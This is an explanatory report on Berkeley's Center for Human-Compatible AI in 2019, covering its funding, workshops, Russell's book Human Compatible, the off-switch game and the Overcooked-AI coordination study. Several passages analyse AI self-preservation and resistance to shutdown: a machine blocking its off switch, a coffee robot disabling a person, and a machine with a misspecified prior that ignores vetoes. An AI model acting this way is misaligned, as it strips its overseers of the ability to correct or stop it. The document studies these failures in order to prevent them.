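# The Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2019: Human Compatible, Overcooked-AI and adversarial policies

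## The Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2019 and its growing workshop

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how people can keep control of artificial intelligence as it grows more capable. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, founded it in 2016 and directs it. In 2019 its work reached a much larger audience. Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers about the problem the center studies, and CHAI researchers released two papers on game-playing agents that do well with the partners or opponents they trained with but fail with others. In one, the researchers paired such agents with people in a cooking game. In the other, they trained opponents that beat such agents by confusing them. The center's annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017, its first year, to 90 in 2019.

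### People and money

In 2016, few people worried about advanced AI had Russell's standing in the field. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook. According to *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020), CHAI's account of its first four years, almost 1,500 universities use it. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grantmaker that prioritized the risks of advanced AI, knew of no equally senior mainstream academic who was more focused on those risks. It recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center. Alongside Russell, it named seven professors: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. CHAI has branches at Cornell and Michigan. By September 2020, the center had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, around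 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of five.

The launch grant came to about $1.1 million a year. Russell thought the center could spend $1.5 to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million, and most of his other research money (from the Future of Life Institute, the US defense research agency DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust) already had a use. Open Philanthropy argued mainly that a well-funded center at a major university would help build the field, by making it easier for researchers to take up AI safety and by helping to establish the subject within machine learning. It gave a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisors.

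Further, smaller grants supported CHAI in 2019. In January the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires staff on behalf of university researchers, received $250,000 to employ machine-learning engineers for CHAI's projects (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers*, 2019). Professors and students had told Open Philanthropy that a shortage of engineering help was holding the center back. In November CHAI itself received $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, 2019). Open Philanthropy recommended another $705,000 to BERI for its work with CHAI.

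The center continued to depend heavily on Open Philanthropy. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy up to June 2022, nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a little over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy provided about 95% of this total.

### The aim, and where CHAI chose to publish

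CHAI wants to replace what Russell calls the standard model, in which AI optimizes a fixed objective that its designers are assumed to know fully and correctly. In the replacement, the machine's purpose is to help people get the future they prefer, but it is uncertain what they prefer and treats their behavior as evidence. The mathematical form of this idea is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan first published in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

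CHAI proposed to rebuild the foundations of AI, and Russell wrote in the progress report that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored." CHAI therefore sent most of its papers to the most selective general conferences on machine learning, AI and robotics, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, rather than to venues attended mainly by safety researchers. The Overcooked-AI paper appeared as a poster at an ICML workshop in June 2019 (CHAI, 2019) and then at NeurIPS. The adversarial policies paper appeared at ICLR the next year. Neither paper requires readers to have a view about superintelligence, because ordinary machine-learning researchers already recognize teamwork with people and robustness under attack as problems.

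It is harder to say whether the strategy worked. Russell and his staff believed the papers had helped make AI safety respectable within mainstream AI, but they were judging their own work. The jobs CHAI's researchers got are somewhat firmer evidence. Hadfield-Menell accepted a post at MIT, and as far as CHAI knew, he was the first person a major university had hired as faculty after a job talk centered on misaligned AI and the new model. Jaime Fernández Fisac went to Princeton and Rohin Shah to the AI company DeepMind. Berkeley's AI admissions committee, which includes several CHAI faculty, also saw more applicants mention the center.

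CHAI's other papers of 2019 mostly tackle smaller pieces of the same problem, how a machine can find out what people want:

- *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, by Shah and colleagues, showed that a machine can infer some human preferences from a single snapshot of the world, without watching anyone act, because people have already shaped that world to suit themselves.
- *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, also led by Shah, asked whether a machine working out someone's goals could learn that person's systematic errors from data, so that the designer need not guess them in advance.
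- *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, dealt with a machine helping a person who is still finding out what they like. (A multi-armed bandit is a problem of repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser does not know at the start.)
- Andrew Critch's paper on bounded Löbian cooperation, named after a theorem in logic, proved that two programs with limited computing power can reach stable cooperation if each is transparent to the other. Without such a result they risk an endless regress, where each will cooperate only if it knows that the other will.

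Unlike the others, Critch's work concerns machines dealing with other machines, and he had begun it at another organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### The workshop

The annual workshop brought together professors, students and researchers who already had a strong interest in reducing existential risks from advanced AI (risks of human extinction or a similarly irreversible disaster). They could meet, argue and start projects together.

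CHAI's first workshop took place on May 5–6, 2017, according to Timelines' wiki page *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. CHAI organized it at short notice and outside office hours, when university staff were not available, so BERI hired an event coordinator (BERI, 2017). Attendance rose quickly after that.

| Year | Participants | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30 | In person |
| 2018 | 50 | In person |
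| 2019 | 90 | In person |
| 2020 | About 150 | Online |
| 2021 | Over 150 | Online |
| 2022 | Nearly 145 | In person, Asilomar, California |
| 2024 | Over 200 | In person, Asilomar, California |

The attendance figures up to 2020 come from CHAI (2020), a post about the first online meeting. That year's jump is a little hard to interpret because the pandemic had moved the event online, so attending required no travel or lodging. But the in-person meeting described in CHAI (2022) drew almost as many people, so most of the increase seems to have been real. The 2024 workshop was the largest up to then, with more than 60 speakers and panelists. Their subjects ranged from the effects of AI on society to adversarial robustness, the study of how systems hold up under deliberate attack.

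CHAI's 2020 workshop, its fourth, was a private event open only to invited guests. CHAI drew up a "highly curated" list from the recommendations of past attendees and, as it did each year, added some newcomers. The workshop consisted of talks, discussion sessions and one-to-one meetings. Selecting people this way makes for good conversation among those who share a concern, but it also lets an existing network choose many of its own new members. This is somewhat at odds with the publishing strategy, which was meant to stop AI safety from becoming a small, closed community. The guest list does seem to have broadened, as CHAI (2021) counted industry researchers and policymakers among the participants as well as academics.

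A little over half of the participants in the 2020 workshop, which was held online, reported that they had made significant changes to their work because of it. The figure is self-reported and does not cover the 2019 workshop. Russell published it in September 2020, about four months after the event, which was too early to tell whether the changes would last. Colleagues had recommended the participants for their interest in the subject, so some might have changed course anyway.

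### Learning to play with and against others

The two best-known CHAI papers of 2019 share a small stock of ideas from reinforcement learning and game theory.

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward, and its surroundings move to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and is now usually a neural network. Training starts with a policy that acts more or less at random and adjusts it, sometimes over millions of attempts, so that actions that tended to lead to more reward become more likely. No one has to show the agent how to do the task, but someone has to supply the reward, and the agent needs a lot of practice.

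When there is a second player, each player's reward depends on what both do. In a zero-sum game, such as Go or chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, as when two people carry a sofa downstairs and either both succeed or both fail. Many situations fall between these extremes, but the cooking game is common-payoff and the contests in the paper on confusing opponents are zero-sum.

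An agent learning a two-player game needs someone to play with, and people are too slow and expensive for millions of rounds. Researchers usually use self-play instead, training the agent with or against copies or past versions of itself, so that its practice partner improves at the same pace. A related method, population-based training (PBT), trains a group of agents together and replaces the worst with altered copies of the best.

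By 2019 these methods had produced strong players of several competitive games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go purely by playing itself and overtook every earlier program. In April 2019 a team of OpenAI agents trained by self-play beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2. A few months earlier, DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten professional StarCraft II players after first imitating human games and then practicing against a league of its own variants. In May, CHAI (2019) pointed out that self-play and population-based training produce agents "very good at coordinating with themselves", which may not help much when the partner is a person.

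Self-play is awkward to analyze because both players keep changing. From either player's point of view the surroundings never stay put: a move that worked yesterday fails today because the other side has learned to answer it. If one player stops learning, this difficulty disappears. Suppose that in state *s* the learner takes action *a* and the other player takes action *b*, and that P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*) is the probability that the game then moves to state *s*′. If the other player follows a fixed policy π, which picks *b* with probability π(*b* | *s*), the learner can average over what that player will do:

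P_fixed(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ_b π(*b* | *s*) · P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*)

The other player's action has dropped out of the left-hand side. The same averaging works for the reward. What remains is an ordinary problem for a single agent, with the second player as one more part of the environment, like gravity or the weather. "Fixed" here does not mean that the player always makes the same move. It can react to what happens and even choose at random, so long as the rule behind its choices stays the same. (If it remembers earlier moves, its memory has to count as part of the state, and the learner may be unable to see that part.)

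Any standard RL method can therefore train the learner without access to the fixed player's internals. The learner only needs to play against or with the fixed player often enough.

Such training produces a good reply to one particular player, which can be far from good play in general. For example, an RL agent might play rock-paper-scissors, gaining a point for a win and losing one for a loss, against an opponent who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always throwing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. Rock breaks even on average and scissors loses 0.25, so the agent will learn to throw paper every time. Anyone who noticed the pattern could beat that policy, even though it is the best possible reply to this opponent.

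If the opponent then switches to throwing scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each, the agent, still throwing paper, loses an average of 0.25 points a round. The rules and the agent are the same, but the mix of situations it meets has changed. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it later meets. In most of machine learning, the shift comes from something like new lighting in a photograph or a different hospital's patients. In a game, the other player alone can cause it, and a player who wants the agent to fail can search for the shift that hurts its performance most.

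## Human Compatible: the argument and its reception

Russell (2019) wrote *Human Compatible* for general readers but also hoped to persuade AI specialists to rethink their basic assumptions. Viking published the book on October 8. The first three chapters explain what intelligence is and how AI might progress, the next three describe the trouble AI could cause, and the last four propose a different way to build it.

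Russell thought superhuman AI was quite unlikely within a few years, because several breakthroughs had to come first, but he also thought nobody could say when they would come. His example was nuclear power. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to atoms for power was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

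### Why fixed objectives fail

AI researchers took their idea of intelligence from an old account of human rationality, in which people act intelligently when they choose actions likely to achieve their objectives. The standard model applies this idea to machines. A route planner, for example, minimizes travel time, and an RL agent maximizes reward. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), which restates the argument, points out that control theory, operations research and much of economics work the same way.

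This is fine as long as the objective is right. In Go, it is easy to define winning. Outside artificial settings like this, people care about far more than anyone can list, and a machine has no reason to protect what its objective leaves out. Russell imagines a superintelligent climate-control system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and concludes that the best method is to eliminate humans.

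Russell's present-day example is social media. Companies set their algorithms to maximize clicks, expecting them to find items that users like. But an algorithm can also get more clicks by making users' views more extreme, since people with more extreme views tend to click more predictably. In the book, Russell counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. That is a strong claim, and in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he wrote only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism.

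Russell argues that a capable machine with the wrong objective would stop people from switching it off, so they could not limit the harm that way even if they noticed the mistake. A machine cannot achieve its goal once it is off, so staying on is useful for almost any goal, as is acquiring money and computing power. It would therefore try to stay on even if nobody had programmed it to want to survive. Russell observes that in stories about genies, the third wish is always to undo the first two. A machine that prevented people from switching it off would deny them that chance to undo their mistake.

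### Three principles and the assistance game

Russell sums up his alternative in three principles, which he offers as guidance for designers and not as rules to write into the code:

1. The machine has one objective, to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes, in the end, from human behavior.

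"Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. "Behavior" includes commands, requests, and even doing nothing. The second principle is the furthest from normal practice. AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that their systems would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of actions, but they kept treating the objective as known.

However, uncertainty about its objective does not by itself change how a machine behaves. A machine that can never learn more about its objective will maximize the average of the possible objectives, just like a standard-model machine with that average as its fixed goal. For uncertainty to make a difference, the machine has to keep receiving information about what people prefer while it runs.

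In an assistance game, a human and a machine receive the same payoff, but only the human knows how to calculate it. The machine begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible payoff function, and revises these probabilities as it observes what the human does. The idea grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, a method Russell proposed in 1998 for inferring the reward behind observed behavior. Pieter Abbeel used that method to fly model helicopters through loops and spirals. His algorithm inferred the path the expert pilot was aiming for, instead of copying the pilot's control movements, and then flew that path better than the pilot could.

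But inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person being observed acts as if alone. A surgeon with a student in the room also explains her steps and points out mistakes to avoid. In an assistance game, the human can teach the machine, and the machine can interpret the human's actions as teaching.

Russell illustrates this with a game about paperclips and staples. Harriet, the human, might value paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55. Robbie, the robot, knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. Harriet makes two items, and Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. On her own, Harriet would make two staples, worth $1.10. If she did so with Robbie watching, he would make 90 more staples, for a total of $50.60. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up ten cents on her own items, but Robbie concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of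 each, for a total of $51.00. At the game's equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, she makes one of each whenever she values paperclips at between 44.6 and 55.4 cents. This code comes from solving the game, without anyone having to specify it for them.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine of this kind would let a person turn it off. In the book's version, Robbie is considering whether to book Harriet an expensive hotel. Call the value of the booking to her *U*. Robbie does not know *U*, and considers every value between −40 and +60 equally likely. He has three options:

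- He can book at once, which is worth +10 on average.
- He can drop the plan, which is worth 0.
- He can tell Harriet the plan and wait, so that she can veto it.

Suppose Harriet knows what she wants. *U* has a 40% chance of being negative, in which case she vetoes the booking and the result is 0. It has a 60% chance of being positive, in which case she lets him go ahead, for an average gain of 30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = +18, which is more than booking at once is worth.

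The same reasoning works for any belief Robbie might have about *U*. Writing E for the average over that belief:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better option between acting and giving up. For any *U*, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both 0 and the average of *U*. On average, then, Robbie does at least as well by leaving the decision to someone who decides correctly as by acting or giving up.

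Robbie's advantage from waiting depends on his doubts. It equals the smaller of the average harm that vetoes prevent and the average benefit that approvals let through. In the hotel example these are 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the advantage is 8. If interrupting Harriet would harm her by more than 8, Robbie should book without asking.

The advantage disappears if Robbie is sure that the plan is good, even when he does not know exactly how good. If he believed that *U* lay between +5 and +60, he would expect Harriet to approve in every case, so her answer could not improve his decision.

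It also shrinks if Harriet makes mistakes. Suppose that with probability *e* she makes the wrong choice, vetoing a good booking or approving a bad one. When she is right, waiting is worth 18 on average. When she is wrong, the good bookings yield nothing and the bad ones go ahead, for an average of 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Altogether:

(1 − *e*) × 18 + *e* × (−8) = 18 − 26*e*

With an error rate *e* of 10%, waiting is still worth +15.4. Once *e* passes 8/26, or about 0.31, waiting is worth less than the +10 from booking at once, so Robbie books without waiting for her. At 0.5, her decision is random and waiting is worth only +5.

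Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a gentler model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. Under that model, Robbie would tolerate an overall error rate of about 36% in the hotel example before acting alone. They also proved that a machine certain of what the human wants has an incentive to defer only if she is perfectly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any belief and any pattern of human error, and showed that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

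Russell thinks a machine should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, a self-driving car should not let its two-year-old passenger switch it off on the freeway. In such cases the machine decides whether the human is fit to overrule it, using its own estimate of *e*. If that estimate is too high, the machine will ignore sensible vetoes.

### Reviews, endorsements and awards

Newspaper reviewers mostly admired Russell's *Human Compatible*. Ian Sample of the *Guardian* found it convincing and called it the most important book on AI that year. Richard Waters of the *Financial Times* praised its "bracing intellectual rigour" and the dry humor that kept it accessible, and Penguin reprinted his praise at the front of the paperback. James McConnachie of the *Times* was less sure, finding the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical ones too easy. In *Times Higher Education*, the Aberystwyth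 University computer scientist John Gilbey (2019) called the book "timely, vivid" and its position a well-argued middle ground, though "far from a road map". He drew attention to the closing chapter, where Russell fears that people will hand over the running of their civilization and lose the ability to take it back. Russell expects the remedy to be more cultural than technical.

The sharpest criticism came from people who study the social effects of AI. In *Nature*, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed Russell's account of present-day misuses but called his account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent". Leslie argued that Russell first reduces intelligence to success in reaching goals and then all but admits that there is more to it. He thought the real control problem was how to rein in the technology's triumphalist creators. In *Can artificial superintelligence match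 its hype?*, Dihal (2020) found the book unusually funny and one of the clearest introductions to AI, but she thought too many people were already writing about superintelligence when algorithmic injustice was more pressing. Both reviewers wanted more about the good that AI was already doing.

Among people already worried about advanced AI, Russell's standing mattered as much as his argument. In his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* (2020), the blogger Scott Alexander treated the book as proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about. Russell also defended his thesis at the 2020 meeting of the American Political Science Association before three critics: Allan Dafoe of Oxford, and Rob Reich and Marietje Schaake of Stanford. The discussion is available on video as *Stuart Russell Human Compatible AI Roundtable*.

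Russell's progress report for CHAI also cites "review comments" from leading scientists. Judea Pearl, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, wrote that the book had made him a convert to Russell's concerns. Yoshua Bengio, another winner, called it essential reading, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called it the most important book he had read in quite some time. Publishers print endorsements like these on book jackets, where readers expect only praise, but Pearl's is still informative because he said that he had changed his mind.

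CHAI states that the book won "best book" awards from the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Daily Telegraph* and *Forbes*. At least some of these were probably year-end recommendations rather than prizes. The paperback credits Sample's praise to the *Guardian*'s Books of the Year, and the book was on the longlist for the *Financial Times* business book award, which is juried.

### Common sense and self-preservation

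Leslie could see no intelligence in a robot that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) developed this thought into an argument in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, an essay for the *New York Times*. She argued that human intelligence is a single integrated system, in which emotions, desires and social judgment cannot easily be separated from reasoning. If machines ever became generally intelligent, she expected their goals to develop along with the rest of their minds, through life in human society, and common sense to temper how they pursued those goals. She also doubted that a machine could combine human flexibility with a computer's speed and precision. She admitted that she could not prove any of these claims.

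She expected general intelligence to take many decades, if not centuries. Her doubt about the speed of progress has not held up, since general-purpose models now do expert work quickly in many fields.

Mitchell's point about goals is harder to settle. Russell can grant that a superintelligent climate system would know that people do not want to die. In the standard model, the system acts on this knowledge only if doing so lowers carbon dioxide. To answer him, Mitchell needs the stronger claim that a machine that can understand human values will also come to share them. Language models give this claim some support, since they learn a good deal of everyday moral judgment from human writing. Humans are weaker evidence for it, because many clever people with a normal upbringing have done terrible things.

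A public argument on Facebook in the days before publication concerned a similar question. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that people seek survival and dominance because evolution gave them those drives, and that machines would lack them unless someone built them in. Russell replied with a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person nearby might switch it off, and the robot's best policy is to press a button that disables the person. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that the robot would have no further reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. Bengio and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who had recently written an essay with LeCun on the subject, joined the discussion.

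Russell was right on the narrow point, since his robot protects itself without any drive to survive. LeCun's answer makes the disagreement one about engineering. It works if designers can think of the necessary safeguards beforehand, but Russell doubts they can. He also devoted a chapter of the book to the skeptics and adapted it for *IEEE Spectrum* as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*.

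### When the machine starts with the wrong beliefs

A more technical objection is that Russell's new model, even if sound, could fail if someone builds it badly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which a machine loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command because programmers made a mistake in the set of reward functions it considers. A person's attempt to switch the machine off is supposed to give it information, but a machine with the wrong hypotheses can explain that information away or learn nothing from it.

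Russell describes the same failure in the book. Suppose Robbie is certain that Harriet values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, when in fact she values them at 12. As evidence comes in, he settles on 25, the closest value he allows, and becomes more and more confident of it. He ends up like a standard-model machine with a wrong objective and no longer asks permission. Overlooking something has the same effect. If Robbie's list of environmental concerns leaves out the color of the sky, he will turn the sky orange to improve sea level and rainfall slightly.

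Russell replies that the machine should never rule out a logically possible preference. This is easy with paperclips, because one can allow for more values, including negative ones. He concedes that it is much harder in the real world, where the machine would have to leave room for an unlimited number of things that nobody has thought to list. CHAI conceded the general point in 2020, when Russell and his staff wrote in the progress report that a machine with a misspecified prior can come to believe, wrongly, that it knows human preferences perfectly, and "can still resist shutdown". They claimed only to have "taken a bite out of" the problem.

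Carey concluded instead that machines should follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly, so that safety would not depend on getting an entire prior right. This is attractive as engineering, but he found problems with the simple ways of doing it. Nate Soares and colleagues had met a similar problem in 2015, when they tried to adjust an agent's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. At best, the agent became indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

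### Preferences that conflict and change

In the basic assistance game, Harriet stands in for all of humanity, but real people want incompatible things. Some want to harm others, and some mainly want to have more than their neighbors. Russell lists these as open problems, along with the old question of how to compare one person's gain with another's loss. By 2020, CHAI had made a start with a theorem on combining the preferences of people who hold different beliefs about the world, but the theorem does not determine how much weight a machine should give each person's wishes.

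People also act against their own preferences. A machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose. To learn preferences from behavior, a machine therefore needs a good account of how people make mistakes. The off-switch calculation depends on the same account.

Change over time seems to be the most serious difficulty, because it affects the first principle. A person's preferences in 2035 will differ from those of 2022, and Russell asks which the machine should serve. A machine designed to satisfy preferences could also succeed by nudging people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. He had criticized social media algorithms for much the same thing. Basing the machine's objective on human preferences does not remove this incentive, and he offers no detailed solution.

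### Making assistance games work

In 2020, CHAI described its new model as only in the first phase of becoming practical. One obstacle was that exact solutions soon become too hard to compute, because the machine must plan while uncertain about the goal and must also model a person who is responding to it. For years researchers studied assistance games mostly in very small worlds.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, made the largest advance in 2025 with AssistanceZero. Their assistant helps a person build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible designs the person wants. They extended AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, with a neural network that predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan. The assistant did better than those trained by ordinary reinforcement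 learning or by imitation, and in a test with real people it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. However, a preference about a Minecraft house is narrow, and it doesn't change while the assistant works.

The companies behind the leading AI assistants have mostly taken a different approach from Russell's. They train large neural networks on human ratings and on tasks that a computer can check, with no explicit list of possible human goals for the machine to be uncertain about. In 2022 Russell thought the next decade would probably bring a shift from pure deep learning back toward systems built on logic and probability, which would suit his approach better, but this has not happened so far.

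*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines a machine that interprets each human action as if the person were working alone, as inverse reinforcement learning does. If an action is the best choice under two different goals, even a perfectly rational person cannot establish which goal is hers by taking it. For example, if the action is the only best choice under her real goal and one of two equally good choices under the other, a machine that starts at even odds will become only two-thirds confident of her real goal. The remedy is for the person to choose actions that reveal her goal, as Harriet does with her ten-cent sacrifice, and for the machine to interpret them with that in mind. The paper works out when a single step of this reasoning is enough to recover an optimal solution of the whole game. Its two-goal result assumes that the machine's hypotheses include the person's real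 goal from the start, so it does not protect against the kind of mistake Carey described.

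## Overcooked-AI: why agents trained with themselves coordinate badly with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that self-play would not produce good teammates for people, despite its victories at Go and Dota 2. Their paper addresses the half of an assistance game in which the machine knows from the start what the person wants and only has to work well with them.

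### What a partner's mistake costs

The argument starts from two small game trees. In each, the machine picks left or right and the human then does the same. In the competitive tree, the machine goes right, where it gets 3 if the human makes the best reply and 7 if the human blunders. In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same payoff, and the machine goes left because that branch contains the best outcome, worth 8. If the human blunders there, both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

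The point holds for larger games too. Write *u*(*a*, *b*) for the machine's payoff when it does *a* and the human does *b*. In a zero-sum game, the machine can choose the action *a*₀ whose worst case is best:

*v* = max_a min_b *u*(*a*, *b*), so *u*(*a*₀, *b*) ≥ *v* for every *b*

In a common-payoff game, it chooses its part of the best joint plan:

*w* = max_a max_b *u*(*a*, *b*), so *u*(*a*₀, *b*) ≤ *w* for every *b*

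In competition the machine has a floor under its score, and a human who departs from best play can only raise it. In teamwork it has a ceiling and no floor. (Trained agents only approximate the ideal competitive policy, which is what the adversarial policies paper exploited.)

Agents that train together can also settle on codes that outsiders wouldn't understand. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. Mixed teams of people and AI had done well at Dota 2 and capture the flag, but Carroll and colleagues suspected that this was due more to the agents' individual skill than to teamwork.

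### The kitchen

Existing test environments were not hard to coordinate in, so the researchers built one. Overcooked-AI is a stripped-down version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs share a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 timesteps, pour it into a dish and serve it, and both receive a reward of 20. At each timestep a chef can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them. A test game lasts 400 timesteps. Each of the five layouts poses a different problem:

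- **Cramped Room** is so small that the chefs easily collide.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** gives one chef a shorter way to the onions and the other a shorter way to the serving counter, so each should do what they are better placed for.
- **Coordination Ring** is a narrow loop, and the chefs have to agree on a direction.
- **Forced Coordination** separates the chefs so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.
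- **Counter Circuit** rewards passing onions across a central counter, though carrying them around it is the more obvious plan.

### Cloned players

Carroll and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and recorded pairs of them playing together. They discarded recordings that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, which left about 16 for most layouts, each about 1,200 timesteps long. They randomly split the recordings in half and trained a behavior-cloned model on each half. Each model is a small neural network that takes in hand-picked features of the kitchen, such as where the nearest onion is, and gives a probability for each of the six actions.

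One clone served as a training partner, and the other, the proxy human, stood in for a real person in the tests. Both often got stuck, for instance by walking into each other forever, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act randomly after three timesteps in the same place. The clones still played much worse than people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

Several kinds of agent then cooked with the proxy human:

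- Self-play agents had trained only with themselves.
- PBT agents came from populations of three, in which each altered copy of the best agent had some of its training settings raised or lowered by a quarter.
- A planner worked out a nearly optimal joint plan for both chefs, made its first move, and planned afresh once it had seen what the partner did.
- A human-aware agent learned by RL in a kitchen that had the first clone built into it. Since the clone was a fixed player, this was an ordinary single-agent problem.

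Human-aware agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often learned to let it do all the cooking. To prevent this, the researchers began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone in every layout except Forced Coordination, where the clone cannot do all the cooking.

### Results with the proxy human

The self-play and PBT agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves and far worse with the proxy human. They struggled to match the first clone, which had only learned to imitate people. The human-aware agent did better.

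A weak partner lowers any agent's score, so the drop alone would be little evidence that the self-play agents coordinated badly. Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the proxy human itself to see how well a team could do with that partner. The self-play agents scored well below this benchmark and the human-aware agent came closer to it, so much of the loss came from how the self-play agents played.

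The planner took so long to compute that the researchers could use it in only two layouts. It too did well with itself and badly with the proxy human, apparently because it planned for a partner who moved without hesitation. A planner given the proxy's exact policy did well, but one given the other clone's policy often got stuck, although both clones came from recordings of the same group of people. The researchers had made every player deterministic to keep the planning manageable, and once a prediction failed, the two chefs could repeat the same few moves until the game ended.

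### Sixty people online

For the user study, the researchers recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk and paired each with one type of agent (self-play, PBT or human-aware) for all five layouts. Teams with the human-aware agent scored higher than teams with the other agents in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The type of agent had a significant effect on reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the human-aware agent outperformed both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the PBT agent (p < .01). In some layouts, its teams also outscored pairs of people.

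This evidence is weaker than the evidence from simulations. The researchers removed 41 games, some because they were broken and others because people seemed to be testing the agent's limits by getting in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). They report the overall effect on all the data as p < .01, but the statistic they give, F(2,250) = 4.10, corresponds to a p-value of about .018. The test also seems to have counted each game as a separate observation, although each person played several, which tends to make p-values too small. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) noted that the error bars in the submitted version overlapped in all but two layouts.

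In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. The agent would stand waiting for the person to take a soup from the top pot while the person was busy filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and PBT agents usually circled in one direction for a given part of the task. When a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person backed off. The human-aware agent used both pots in Asymmetric Advantages. In Coordination Ring, it kept its direction when fetching a soup by the shorter route, but tended to adapt to the person's direction when carrying onions.

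People could also work around an agent's habits, which the proxy human could not. In Cramped Room, the self-play and PBT agents always delivered soup by the same path, even when someone was blocking it, and people learned to stay out of the way. Carroll and colleagues think this is why the human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with real people, since learning the partner's habits helped the rigid agents most. The human-aware agent also lost some of its advantage because the clone was a poor model of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two layouts where it only matched the other agents.

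Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the basic idea was old. Researchers in human-robot interaction had long known not to treat people as optimal, as the paper acknowledges. Showing this for deep reinforcement learning was new, at a time when agents trained by self-play were winning famous matches.

### Human data or just variety?

Carroll and colleagues raised a rival explanation themselves. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so it leads the agent into more varied situations. That variety may be all the agent needs, whether or not the clone resembles a person.

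They thought this unlikely for two reasons. First, PBT is supposed to make agents more robust, but it did not help. This was a weak test, because PBT offered little variety with three agents rewarded for playing alike. Second, the planner still did badly when its model of its partner was wrong, even though it can plan from any situation, however unfamiliar. This is better evidence.

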